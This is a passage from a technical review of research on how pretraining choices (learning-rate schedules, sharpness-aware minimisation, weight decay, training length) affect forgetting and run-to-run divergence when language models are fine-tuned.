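*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* comes closer to separating the two, because many of its experiments hold the pretraining length fixed and vary the learning rate schedule. Watts and colleagues did over 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. Most of the models had 20, 60 or 150 million parameters, and they were pretrained on 4 to 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning used at most 10 million tokens and covered five datasets: code (StarCoder), two collections of mathematics problems (GSM8K and StackMathQA), instructions with answers (Tülu-3) and texts about music (MusicPile).

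Any comparison of forgetting between models has to account for how much each one learned, because a model that barely learns the new task will also barely forget. Suppose that, at the same fine-tuning learning rate, model A's pretraining loss rises by 0.1 and model B's by 0.2, but B learns much more of the new task. If A's loss would rise by 0.4 by the time it had learned as much as B, then B is the better model to fine-tune.

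Watts and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each base model at many learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.01, and measured each run's loss on the new data and on pretraining data. The best runs from each base model form a frontier, which gives the lowest pretraining loss the model can retain at each level of loss on the new data. Base models can then be compared at equal loss on the new data. Settings that harm the base model are at a disadvantage in this comparison, because a model that starts with a higher pretraining loss can match the others only if that loss rises less during fine-tuning.

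### Higher peak learning rates

Watts and colleagues pretrained a model with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens at five peak learning rates: 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0006, 0.001 and 0.003. The base model had its lowest loss at 0.0003, so a developer looking only at pretraining would choose that rate. After fine-tuning on code, however, every increase in the peak rate improved the frontier, up to and including 0.003.

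This result contradicts the simple form of the hypothesis. If training closer to instability made a model more fragile, the model trained at ten times the best learning rate for the base model should have forgotten the most, but it forgot the least. This is consistent with the theory that a high learning rate keeps training out of sharp regions, and with the fall in curvature already described for these models.

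Part of the benefit of training at a learning rate of 0.003 may arise because the model had learned less and so had less to lose. This cannot explain the whole sweep, because the model trained at 0.0001 had also learned less than the one trained at 0.0003, yet it had higher curvature and a worse frontier.

One remaining gap is that the sweep stopped at a learning rate where pretraining still produced a usable model. Watts and colleagues did not look for the rate at which training fails and then compare several models trained just below it. In such runs, a small change in settings or an unlucky batch might determine whether training recovers from an instability. Extrapolating the trend from 0.0001–0.003 to that point would therefore be a guess.

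The frontiers also describe the average change under fine-tuning but not how much results vary between runs. A high learning rate could reduce average forgetting and still make the result of a single fine-tuning run harder to predict, and this sweep would not show it.

### Shorter decay, or none

Watts and colleagues also varied the length of the decay in a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of training and lowers it in a short final phase. They trained every run on 192 billion tokens and changed only the share spent on decay, which lowered the rate to 10% of its peak. The base model had its lowest loss when decay took up 20% of training. After fine-tuning on code, the frontier improved as the decay got shorter and was best at 5%, the shortest they tried.

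Because total training length was fixed, this experiment is more direct evidence than the runs of Springer and colleagues that learning-rate decay itself increases sensitivity. It doesn't rule out an effect of length, since a model could also become more sensitive during a long phase at a constant learning rate.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) left out the decay altogether and used much larger models, of 1 and 8 billion parameters. They compared a constant learning rate of 0.0003 with cosine, linear and warmup-stable-decay schedules that ended at either 10% of that rate or zero. They then fine-tuned every model on the Tülu-3 instructions. Some models first went through mid-training, an extra stage on higher-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, with or without further decay.

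The table gives the results for the constant rate relative to the best schedule with decay, which may differ between columns.

| Model and training | Loss before fine-tuning | Average benchmark score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | +0.062 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | +0.102 | +1.1 |
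| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | +1.4 |

In all six comparisons, the constant learning rate gave a worse model before fine-tuning and a better one after it. The gains are small, and Yano and colleagues report a single score for each schedule, so it is unclear how many of the individual differences would hold with a different seed. The agreement across all six comparisons is stronger evidence than any one of them.

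The averages also hide some losses from avoiding decay. After mid-training and fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model with a constant learning rate scored 54.7 on grade-school mathematics, against 47.3 for the best model with decay. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 42.9, against 49.6. These scores combine what a model kept with what it learned, whereas the frontiers of Watts and colleagues show the two separately.

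Yano and colleagues attribute the gains to flatness. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and found it two to three times higher in the 1-billion-parameter models with decay. Among these models, sharper ones tended to score lower after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.709. But they compared only seven schedules, and a correlation across seven points must exceed about 0.75 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They acknowledge that the sample is small.

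Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning supplied the learning-rate decay that constant-rate pretraining left out, and with it some of the drop in loss that the other models had already had. The fine-tuning runs used a cosine schedule that fell to zero. In the experiment without mid-training, the constant-rate models did best when fine-tuning began at 0.0003, the rate at which pretraining ended, whereas most of the others did best at 0.0001. Deferred decay and flatness could both contribute, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

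### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

Learning rates affect sharpness only indirectly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) aims at flat regions directly by minimising the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε).

Finding the true maximum at every step would take too long, so SAM takes the gradient g at the current weights θ, moves uphill to θ + ρg/‖g‖ and computes a second gradient there. It then returns to θ and uses the second gradient for the update.

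The second gradient is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖. The added term is ρ times the gradient of ‖g‖, so SAM approximately minimises L + ρ‖g‖, the loss plus a penalty for steep slopes. This favours flat regions because the slope near the bottom of a narrow ravine becomes steep within a short distance, which makes the penalty large.

The original SAM objective also favors the flatter of two equally low minima. With ρ = 0.05, the value Watts and colleagues used, the highest loss within a distance ρ of a minimum is 0.025 above the bottom if the curvature is 20, but only 0.00125 above it if the curvature is 1.

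### What SAM does to forgetting

In the 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on StarCoder raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after ordinary training with AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and by only 0.1 after training with SAM. At the same fine-tuning loss, SAM therefore reduced forgetting by 80%. The benefit was smallest on Tülu-3, probably because its text is closer to the pretraining data. The benefit grew with longer pretraining and was larger in the models with 60 and 150 million parameters than in those with 20 million. Watts and colleagues tuned the learning rates for AdamW and reused them for SAM, which should have favoured AdamW.

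Models trained with SAM forgot less than those trained with AdamW, even when Watts and colleagues compared base models with equal pretraining loss. The comparison was needed because the SAM models had a similar or higher loss before fine-tuning, so SAM might have helped only by slowing training down, like stopping before catastrophic overtraining set in. On StarCoder, MusicPile and StackMathQA, the AdamW models became more fragile once their base loss had fallen to around 3.43, while the SAM models did not at any training length tested. This is also evidence against the idea that a better base model must be more fragile.

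SAM computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Watts and colleagues used it only while the learning rate decayed, over the last 10% of training. This kept much of the benefit and added only about 10% to the compute. The result suggests that curvature matters most late in training, as one would expect if the decay lets sharpness rise.

They then applied the idea to a larger model, OLMo-2-1B. Starting from a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens, they trained it on another 50 billion with a falling learning rate, once with AdamW and once with SAM. The two versions were nearly equal before fine-tuning, averaging 43.2 and 42.9 on ten benchmarks. They measured forgetting by the drop in this average, again at matched fine-tuning loss.

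| Fine-tuning data | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| MusicPile (music) | None, according to the paper's conclusion |

The paper describes the SAM model as more robust on all four datasets in its results section, but says in its conclusion that SAM did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. MusicPile was one of the two datasets on which SAM had helped the small models most. If the conclusion is right, a benefit at 60 million parameters would not reliably predict a benefit on the same dataset at 1 billion.

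Watts and colleagues also tested quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits and so perturbs a model without any new data. Reducing OLMo-2-1B to 4 bits lowered its benchmark average by 4.3 points after AdamW and by 2.6 after SAM, both measured from the AdamW model's 43.2. This is the 40% improvement the paper highlights. Most of it comes from GSM8K, where the AdamW model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. On the other nine benchmarks, the average drop was 2.3 points after AdamW and 1.9 after SAM, so SAM still helped, but the improvement was only about 17%.

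### Weight decay and the ability to learn

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) studied weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step by subtracting ηwθ, where w is the strength of the decay. Developers commonly set w to 0.1. Despite the similar name, weight decay is different from learning rate decay, which lowers the learning rate during training.

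Han and colleagues pretrained Llama-2 models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models in the 1-billion class, changing only w, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. On the six reasoning tasks, the best results came from w = 1.0 in models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and from w = 0.3 in the model pretrained on 140. As with the learning rate, the value that produced the best base model was usually not the best one for fine-tuning. In the longer-trained OLMo-2 model, raising w from 0.1 to 0.3 and 1.0 increased the base loss from 2.6088 to 2.6208 and 2.7064, but both higher values gave better reasoning scores after fine-tuning.

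The result also held at three pretraining learning rates and across 216 fine-tuned models that varied in learning rate, batch size and weight decay during fine-tuning. Within this range of models, there is good evidence that stronger weight decay causes better learning.

However, models that learn new tasks better don't always forget less. Han and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks plasticity, and a more plastic model may also be easier to change in unwanted ways. When they compared scores on five general benchmarks before and after fine-tuning on reasoning, the more plastic models tended to end with higher scores, but some had also lost more. Models pretrained with higher peak learning rates or SAM retained more for the same amount of learning. With weight decay, at least some of the extra learning may instead come with more forgetting. Developers therefore can't assume that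 a model that is easy to fine-tune will also resist later changes.

One of the twelve tasks concerned safety. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 safety examples, then scored the harmfulness of the models' answers to 100 harmful requests. Models with stronger weight decay learned the safe behaviour better. Han and colleagues did not fine-tune the models again to see whether the behaviour would last.

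The other three papers do not test this either. All of them fine-tune a base model once, whereas a customer usually fine-tunes a model that has already been through safety training. Safety training can change the curvature again, particularly if its learning rate decays to zero, as it did in the fine-tuning runs of Yano and colleagues. A model that is in a flat region after pretraining may therefore be in a sharp one when the customer receives it.

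## Tests on checkpoints of released language models

Some developers publish checkpoints saved throughout pretraining as well as the finished model. Other researchers can fine-tune several of these checkpoints with the same recipe and see how the result changes over pretraining. This lets them study models with billions of parameters without paying to pretrain them. But the checkpoints all come from one run, and in most runs the learning rate falls as the number of tokens rises, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused a change.

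### Overtraining in OLMo-1B

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six checkpoints of OLMo-1B, saved after 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens. One of their datasets was Anthropic-HH, which has about 180,000 instructions, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They used only the preferred responses. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best chat performance and averaged three runs.

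The base model improved throughout pretraining, but its fine-tuned versions did not. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it was back at the level of the checkpoint from halfway through pretraining, at 1.5 trillion tokens.

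Sometimes the damage appeared only on tasks other than the new one. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on the image tasks kept rising with later checkpoints, but scores on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, eventually fell.

Springer and colleagues saw no catastrophic overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This does not show that larger models are immune. Three trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for this model, compared with 3,000 for the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model, which came from the earlier OLMo family. They also tested checkpoints only from the first stage of OLMo 2's training, in which the learning rate falls slowly, and none from the second stage, in which it decays steeply over a short period.

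### A repeat with a gentler transition

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2026) repeated the OLMo-1B experiment on seven checkpoints between 1.4 and 3.1 trillion tokens, with three orderings of the data for each setting. Fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH took 141 steps and 37 million tokens, about 0.001% of the last checkpoint's pretraining tokens. Later checkpoints again performed worse after ordinary fine-tuning. The repeat confirms the measurement, but because the checkpoints come from the same pretraining run, it cannot show that a second run would behave the same way.

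Patil and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was the sudden switch from pretraining data to instructions. They therefore tried loss smoothing, which starts with the pretraining loss and moves gradually to the instruction loss. At step t, the model minimises

(1 − α)L_pre + αL_inst, with α = min(t/τ, 1).

With τ = 64, for example, the pretraining loss has three quarters of the weight at step 16 and none from step 64 onwards. They also tested constant replay, which gives each loss half the weight throughout.

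Both methods reduced the decline. With loss smoothing, performance held steady or rose from one checkpoint to the next, and the best result on a second instruction dataset, Tulu-v1, came from the last checkpoint. Patil and colleagues tried three values of τ but only one version of ordinary fine-tuning, so comparing the best results favors smoothing. Constant replay also had only one version and still helped, so this advantage probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

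The fragility of a late checkpoint thus depends partly on how someone fine-tunes it. But both remedies need the pretraining data or a good substitute, and a customer who adapts someone else's model may have neither.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that the longer a model was pretrained, the more the choice of fine-tuning dataset affected its behaviour. Each intermediate checkpoint was made into two chat models, one fine-tuned on the instruction dataset Anthropic-HH and the other on Alpaca. Yet later checkpoints fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH were about equally good as chat models, each winning nearly half of its comparisons with the fine-tuned final checkpoint. A developer who measured only chat quality would therefore have missed the dataset's growing influence.

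### Measuring sharpness and feature drift

None of these experiments measured curvature. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* did, for five models with public checkpoints. Computing the largest Hessian eigenvalue was too expensive at this size, so Rofin and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions change when noise is added to its weights:

estimated sharpness = average of KL(p_θ₊ε, p_θ), with ε ~ N(0, σ²).

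Here p_θ is the model's next-token distribution, p_θ₊ε is that distribution after adding noise ε to the weights, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The test used text from a public pretraining dataset, a noise level σ of 0.00001 and ten random draws of noise per batch.

For noise this small, the average divergence is approximately ½σ² times the trace of the matrix of the divergence's second derivatives with respect to the weights. The measure is therefore closer to the average curvature over all directions than to the sharpness λ. Rofin and colleagues compared it with λ in Pythia-14m, which is small enough that both can be computed, and the two followed each other closely through pretraining. That is reassuring, but the models of interest are roughly 70 to 570 times larger.

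They also wanted to know how far fine-tuning changes a model's internal features. At a given layer, they recorded the activations (the numbers the layer passes on) of the base model and the fine-tuned model, and found the k directions in which each set of activations varies most. If the rows of Q_base and Q_FT hold these directions, the mean principal angle is

(1/k) Σ arccos σᵢ(Q_base Q_FTᵀ),

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value. An angle of zero means that the two models use the same subspace at that layer. Suppose k = 2 and the activations of each model lie mostly in a plane. If the two planes share one direction and are tilted by 30° in the other, the angles are 0° and 30°, and their mean is 15°.

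Rofin and colleagues tested whether the rotation in Gemma 3 also changed the meaningful features, which a rotation could in principle leave intact. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into more interpretable features, and found that the change in those features correlated almost perfectly with the angle.

### What happened when the learning rate fell

Two of the five models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, were trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. In both, estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall.

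Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned successive checkpoints on Anthropic-HH for 500 steps and measured forgetting as the drop in average accuracy on six general benchmarks. At high fine-tuning learning rates, forgetting in SmolLM3 stayed flat during the constant learning-rate phase and rose suddenly when decay began. Feature drift followed the same pattern in the four layers they examined.

This bears on whether being close to an instability boundary makes a model fragile. Language-model runs tend to leave the edge of stability once the learning rate decays far enough. If SmolLM3 did the same, its checkpoints from near the edge forgot less than the later ones.

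A model can forget more during fine-tuning and still end up better, because the base model improves during decay. Suppose fine-tuning lowers accuracy from 60 to 55 for a checkpoint taken before decay, and from 65 to 57 for one taken after it. Forgetting rises from 5 points to 8, but the decayed model still scores 2 points higher after fine-tuning. The OLMo-1B results concern the final score, whereas the SmolLM3 results concern the drop. The increased forgetting in SmolLM3 is therefore evidence for the mechanism behind catastrophic overtraining, but does not by itself show that catastrophic overtraining occurred.

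### Lower fine-tuning rates

The fine-tuning learning rate also matters. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four finished models with about one billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) at a range of constant learning rates. They ended each run when its validation loss stopped improving or after 30,000 steps, and compared runs at equal training loss.

Every model lost some general ability, but at any given training loss, models fine-tuned at lower learning rates had lost less. Their internal features had also rotated less. On a second dataset, Tülu 3, most of the forgetting happened early and accuracy then stayed roughly level.

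Rofin and colleagues argue that the size of the weight changes cannot easily explain this result, since all runs reached the same training loss. That argument is weak, because two models can reach the same loss after their weights change by very different amounts. Springer and colleagues found that weights changed more at higher fine-tuning learning rates in their small models, so larger changes may account for part of the extra forgetting. Whatever the cause, the result is useful to developers because a lower learning rate achieved the same training loss with less forgetting.

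Models with equal training loss may also perform differently on new instructions, and Rofin and colleagues deliberately left that performance out of their main comparison. They recommend the smallest fine-tuning learning rate that does not harm performance on the new task, but their data are not enough to determine that rate. A lower rate can leave the model worse at the new task, as in the controlled runs of Springer and colleagues.

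### Decay or token count

Rofin and colleagues conclude that learning-rate decay, not the token count alone, drives catastrophic overtraining. Springer and colleagues had reason to think otherwise, because sensitivity grew with the length of pretraining even in their controlled runs, where the learning rate always decayed to zero.

The two findings are compatible, because the designs vary different things.

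| Design | Tokens | Pretraining learning rate | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B checkpoints (Springer and colleagues; Patil and colleagues) | Increase | Falls at the same time | Which of the two matters |
| Separate small runs (Springer and colleagues) | Differ between runs | Ends at zero in every run | Whether longer time at low rates is the cause |
| SmolLM3 checkpoints (Rofin and colleagues) | Increase throughout | Constant, then falls | Whether decay does more damage after more tokens |

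The controlled runs rule out the explanation that longer-trained models are more sensitive only because they finish at a lower learning rate. But they do not equalise the time spent at low rates, so if sharpness takes time to rise after the rate falls, the account of Rofin and colleagues also predicts that longer runs will be more sensitive.

SmolLM3 is a better test of token count alone. Its learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter. OLMo-1B had already deteriorated at a similar ratio of tokens to parameters. If training on many tokens were enough to make a model fragile, forgetting should have grown during SmolLM3's constant phase, but it did not. This comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in other ways. It also does not show whether the same learning-rate decay would have done less damage after 1 trillion tokens.

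Answering that question requires decaying the learning rate from several points in one run. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) did this with a 160-million-parameter model in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, though they measured the damage from quantisation, not from fine-tuning. They trained the model at a constant learning rate, branched off copies at five points between 12 and 82 billion tokens, and decayed the learning rate of each copy. They also decayed it in the main run, which ended at 100 billion tokens. Quantisation error jumped during every decay and ended at a comparable level, despite the roughly eightfold difference in tokens. With cosine schedules, however, error increased with the length of the run.

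This is the clearest evidence that the schedule can produce what looks like an effect of token count. Token count still had some effect, since error rose slightly even at a constant learning rate. In a 70-million-parameter model, error also grew with the token budget under warmup-stable-decay, though more slowly than under cosine. The longest 160-million-parameter run had about 625 tokens per parameter, far fewer than Springer and colleagues' longest run. Quantisation also differs from fine-tuning, because it rounds the existing weights instead of moving them in directions determined by the new data.

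### How strong is the causal claim?

Rofin and colleagues argue that decay makes the model sharper and that sharpness makes it forget more. They title one section "Catastrophic Overtraining is Caused by Sharpening", but concede in their limitations that the evidence from checkpoints is correlational.

For the first link, they point out that developers choose when decay begins, so a rise in sharpness at exactly that moment suggests that decay caused it. Rising sharpness can't have triggered the decay, but other changes made at the same time could have caused the rise. The OLMo 2 team, for instance, switched to higher-quality data when the steep decay began. When Rofin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of decay in SmolLM3, sharpness did not rise as expected, possibly because the run was too short.

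Other experiments support this link better. Yano and colleagues found higher curvature in models they had pretrained with learning-rate decay. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues computed Hessian eigenvalues in their 160-million-parameter model. At a constant learning rate, only the largest eigenvalue rose early on, while the others stayed small. During decay, all 25 eigenvalues they tracked increased. An arbitrary update is more likely to harm a model whose loss curves more sharply in many directions.

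The best evidence for the second link is the OLMo-2-1B experiment in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. The version trained with SAM forgot less than the other version on three of four datasets. The two versions differed only in their optimiser, so neither token count nor the learning-rate schedule can explain this result. SAM showed no clear benefit on the fourth dataset, which suggests that average flatness does not protect a model against every kind of update.

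Together, these experiments make it likely that decay increases sensitivity, partly through its effect on curvature. The evidence that token count is a separate cause is weaker, mainly because the experiments that show its effect most clearly used schedules in which longer training also meant more time at low learning rates.

### Larger models and later stages of training

Evidence about larger models is less direct. Apertus shows that sharpness rises with learning-rate decay at 8 billion parameters, and in the experiments of Yano and colleagues, models of that size also did better after fine-tuning when they were pretrained without decay. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that quantisation error in OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters grew gradually while the learning rate fell slowly, then rose sharply during the final steep decay. These results don't suggest that the sensitivity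 disappears with size, but a convincing test of forgetting would require fine-tuning large checkpoints from before and after that final decay.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that averaging the weights of several models can undo some of the sensitivity to quantisation. The OLMo 2 team had trained several copies of its larger models through learning-rate decay, each on a different ordering of the data, and averaged their weights. Quantisation degraded the averaged models less than any single copy. In the 160-million-parameter model, averaging checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase gave a worse model than learning-rate decay when both were kept at full precision, but a better one when both were quantised to 3 bits.

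Sensitivity can also change after pretraining. In SmolLM3, quantisation error fell when the team extended the length of text the model could handle, rose sharply during mid-training on reasoning, and fell again through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The released model is a weighted average of the preference-trained model and a mid-training checkpoint, and was more robust than either. Because several stages changed the weights after pretraining, a customer who wants to know how fragile this model is would have to test the released version rather than rely on the sharpness of the pretrained checkpoint.

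## Experiments that fine-tune two nearly identical copies of a model

Most of the experiments so far measured shift, the average effect of fine-tuning. To measure spread, researchers have to start several runs from almost the same point and see how far apart they end. Runs with different random seeds get the data in different orders, which adds new differences at every step and makes it hard to tell how much of the final gap comes from the model's own sensitivity. A cleaner test is to make one tiny change to a copy of the model, then fine-tune the original and the copy in exactly the same way.

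### How the method works

Frankle and colleagues introduced the basic design in 2020. They trained a network for a while, copied it, trained the copies on differently ordered data and measured the loss barrier between the results. Copies made very early ended in different basins, while copies made later ended in the same one. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the remaining randomness. Their procedure is as follows:

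1. Train a network up to some step, or take a pretrained checkpoint and start fine-tuning it.
2. Copy the network and perturb the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies on the same examples in the same order, with deterministic computation.
4. Measure the loss barrier between the two trained networks.
5. Compare their internal representations.

Without a perturbation, the two copies were identical after fine-tuning, so any final difference comes from the perturbation and how training changed it.

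The perturbation was either random noise or the gradient of one extra mini-batch, a direction that training might have taken. Kwok and colleagues measured the perturbation's size relative to the network's weights at initialisation, so a perturbation of 0.01 is about 1% of the overall size of those weights.

If the trained copies have weights θ_A and θ_B, the barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

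L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

L is the loss on the current task's training data. If the two copies have losses of 0.1 and 0.2, and the point halfway between them has a loss of 0.65, the barrier is at least 0.5, because the two copies' losses average 0.15. In a quadratic bowl, however sharp, the loss at the midpoint never exceeds the average of the losses at the two ends, so sharpness alone cannot produce such a barrier.

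Kwok and colleagues compared the two networks' representations using angular CKA (centred kernel alignment), which can reveal differences between networks that are equally accurate. They fed 1,000 inputs to both networks and recorded the activations near the output. For each network, they computed how similar the activations were for every pair of inputs, then compared the two tables of similarities. The result is an angle, which is 0° if the networks relate the inputs to each other in the same way and 90° if the two patterns of similarity have nothing in common.

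### A single weight at the start of training

The first tests used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. Changing a single initial weight was enough to send the two copies to different basins. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) recounts a similar 2021 finding by Summers and Dinneen that one-bit changes to the initial weights led to very different final models.

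The network quickly became less sensitive to perturbations. When Kwok and colleagues applied the same small perturbations 0.5% of the way through training, the barriers were much lower. Halfway through, only perturbations of about 10% produced a barrier. The learning rate rose over the first 2% of training, so the network became more stable even while its steps grew larger.

The two copies might have learned the same features in different neurons, since swapping neurons along with their connections leaves a network's function unchanged. Kwok and colleagues tested this by reordering one copy's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, but this did not lower the barriers. A better matching algorithm might still lower them. However, the copies' representations also differed more when the barrier was higher, which suggests that they had learned different functions.

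Even a graphics processor's rounding errors are larger than the change to that single weight, so repeating a pretraining run exactly is very difficult. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model twice more from its original seed, then gave all three versions the same safety training. They compared which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) worked on each version. The reruns differed from the original almost as much as models pretrained with new seeds did.

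### Pretrained models

Fine-tuning starts well after the chaotic early phase of training, and pretrained models were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Perturbations of up to 1% produced no measurable barrier when fine-tuning started from late checkpoints. This fits the common view, summarised in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay in the same basin. However, a checkpoint from the first 0.24% of pretraining behaved more like an untrained network.

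Language models did not always become more stable with longer pretraining. Kwok and colleagues took public checkpoints of the language model MultiBERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps and fine-tuned each on five tasks. The checkpoint with the longest pretraining had the largest barriers on two of them, QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and RTE (deciding whether one text follows from another).

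That checkpoint was also the most accurate after fine-tuning.

| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 20,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 2 million steps (largest barriers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 84% | 89% | 91% |
| RTE | 64% | 64% | 66% |

Kwok and colleagues speculate that the last checkpoint had overfitted its pretraining data and become brittle, citing its lower accuracy on the two tasks before fine-tuning. But all three checkpoints scored between 44% and 54% then, which is about chance for questions with two possible answers, so the differences are weak evidence for overfitting.

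OLMo-1B showed the same pattern. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints from 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens into training and fine-tuned each on GSM8K for 5,000 steps, and the later checkpoints had higher barriers. The researchers also tested a vision transformer, an image model built like a language model. The version given an extra round of training beforehand had barriers about ten times as high as the version without it.

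In OLMo-1B, longer pretraining may increase both forgetting and the divergence between nearly identical runs, but the falling learning rate could be the cause instead, as in the earlier OLMo-1B experiments. Kwok and colleagues also averaged only two runs for each fine-tuning setting. But their method probably understates how far ordinary runs diverge. When they continued training two copies of ResNet-20 on differently ordered data, the barriers were at least as high as those caused by a single perturbation of comparable size.

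### Why simple chaos is a poor guide

If the growth factor from the theory of chaotic training stays above 1, the difference between two copies should grow exponentially, and a perturbation ten times as large should leave them ten times as far apart.

In Kwok and colleagues' experiments on ResNet-20, neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially. The curves for large and small perturbations were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned ResNet-50 from a late checkpoint, increasing the perturbation a thousandfold, from 0.001% to 1%, increased the final distance between the copies by less than 3%, from 39.4 to 40.4 units.

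One possible explanation is that the difference grows very fast at first and then levels off. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports a clear exponential phase in a small network, lasting about 30 passes through the data, though nearby runs separated only at some learning rates. A developer still cannot use the growth factor |1 − ηλ| to forecast how far apart two fine-tuning runs will end up.

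### Distance between weights and the barrier

The distance between two fine-tuned models is easy to compute, but it does not reliably show whether they are in different basins. In ResNet-20, copies that were farther apart had higher barriers. In fine-tuned BERT models this relationship was weak, and it almost disappeared on QNLI and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement. The ResNet-50 copies had no barrier between them even though they were about 40 units apart.

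Kwok and colleagues suggest in their main text that the relationship may hold only in smaller models, but in their appendix, OLMo-1B, the largest language model they tested, showed a clearer correlation than BERT. Differences in representations were more consistent, rising with the barrier in BERT on both tasks where they made the comparison. Comparing activations or answers is therefore a better way for a developer to check whether two fine-tuned copies have diverged than measuring the distance between their weights.

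### Warmup, batch size and high learning rates

Kwok and colleagues lowered the barriers in ResNet-20 by lengthening the warmup, during which the learning rate rises to its peak, from 2% to 20% of training. A wider and shallower network was also more stable. Combining the two changes improved stability further but did not remove the barriers caused by perturbations at initialisation.

The evidence on batch size is less clear. The main text of *The Butterfly Effect* lists larger batches among the settings that improve stability, but the appendix reports that larger batches led to higher barriers. In earlier work, Altıntaş and colleagues (2023) varied the training noise instead of adding a single perturbation. They found that larger batches, longer warmup and lower learning rates all made training more stable, which supports the main text on batch size. The main text and appendix of *The Butterfly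 Effect* are also inconsistent about weight decay.

These results don't necessarily contradict the finding of Watts and colleagues that models pretrained at higher peak learning rates forget less, because the two kinds of experiment measure different things at different times.

| | ResNet-20 perturbation experiments | Pretraining experiments of Watts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate that varies | The one in use after the perturbation | The one used earlier, in pretraining |
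| What they compare | Two copies at the end of the same run | A model before and after fine-tuning |
| What they measure | Loss barrier | Rise in pretraining loss |

A high learning rate can amplify small differences between copies while it is in use, especially just after initialisation, when the network is most sensitive. Over a whole run, it also tends to leave the model in a flatter region of the loss landscape before later fine-tuning. A long warmup followed by a high peak could therefore make the run more reproducible and produce a model that forgets less.

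In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the first effect in language models. They perturbed copies of a 77-million-parameter model at ten points in pretraining, then trained each pair on identical data for 200 steps. The final difference between the copies' updates had a correlation of 0.98 with the learning rate at the time of the perturbation, but only 0.22 with an estimate of curvature. All ten checkpoints came from one run, so other changes during training could explain part of the correlation with the learning rate.

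Researchers could test both effects directly by taking base models pretrained at different peak learning rates, fine-tuning perturbed copies of each, and comparing the barriers. Kwok and colleagues varied the length of pretraining but not its learning rate, and the frontiers that Watts and colleagues report do not show spread. If the curvature theory also applies to spread, models pretrained at higher rates should have lower barriers.

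### Basins and behaviour

Two models in different basins can behave identically. In the earlier example with the loss ½(uv − 1)², the weights u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 give the same predictions and zero loss. Halfway between them, both weights are zero and the loss is 0.5, so the barrier is 0.5.

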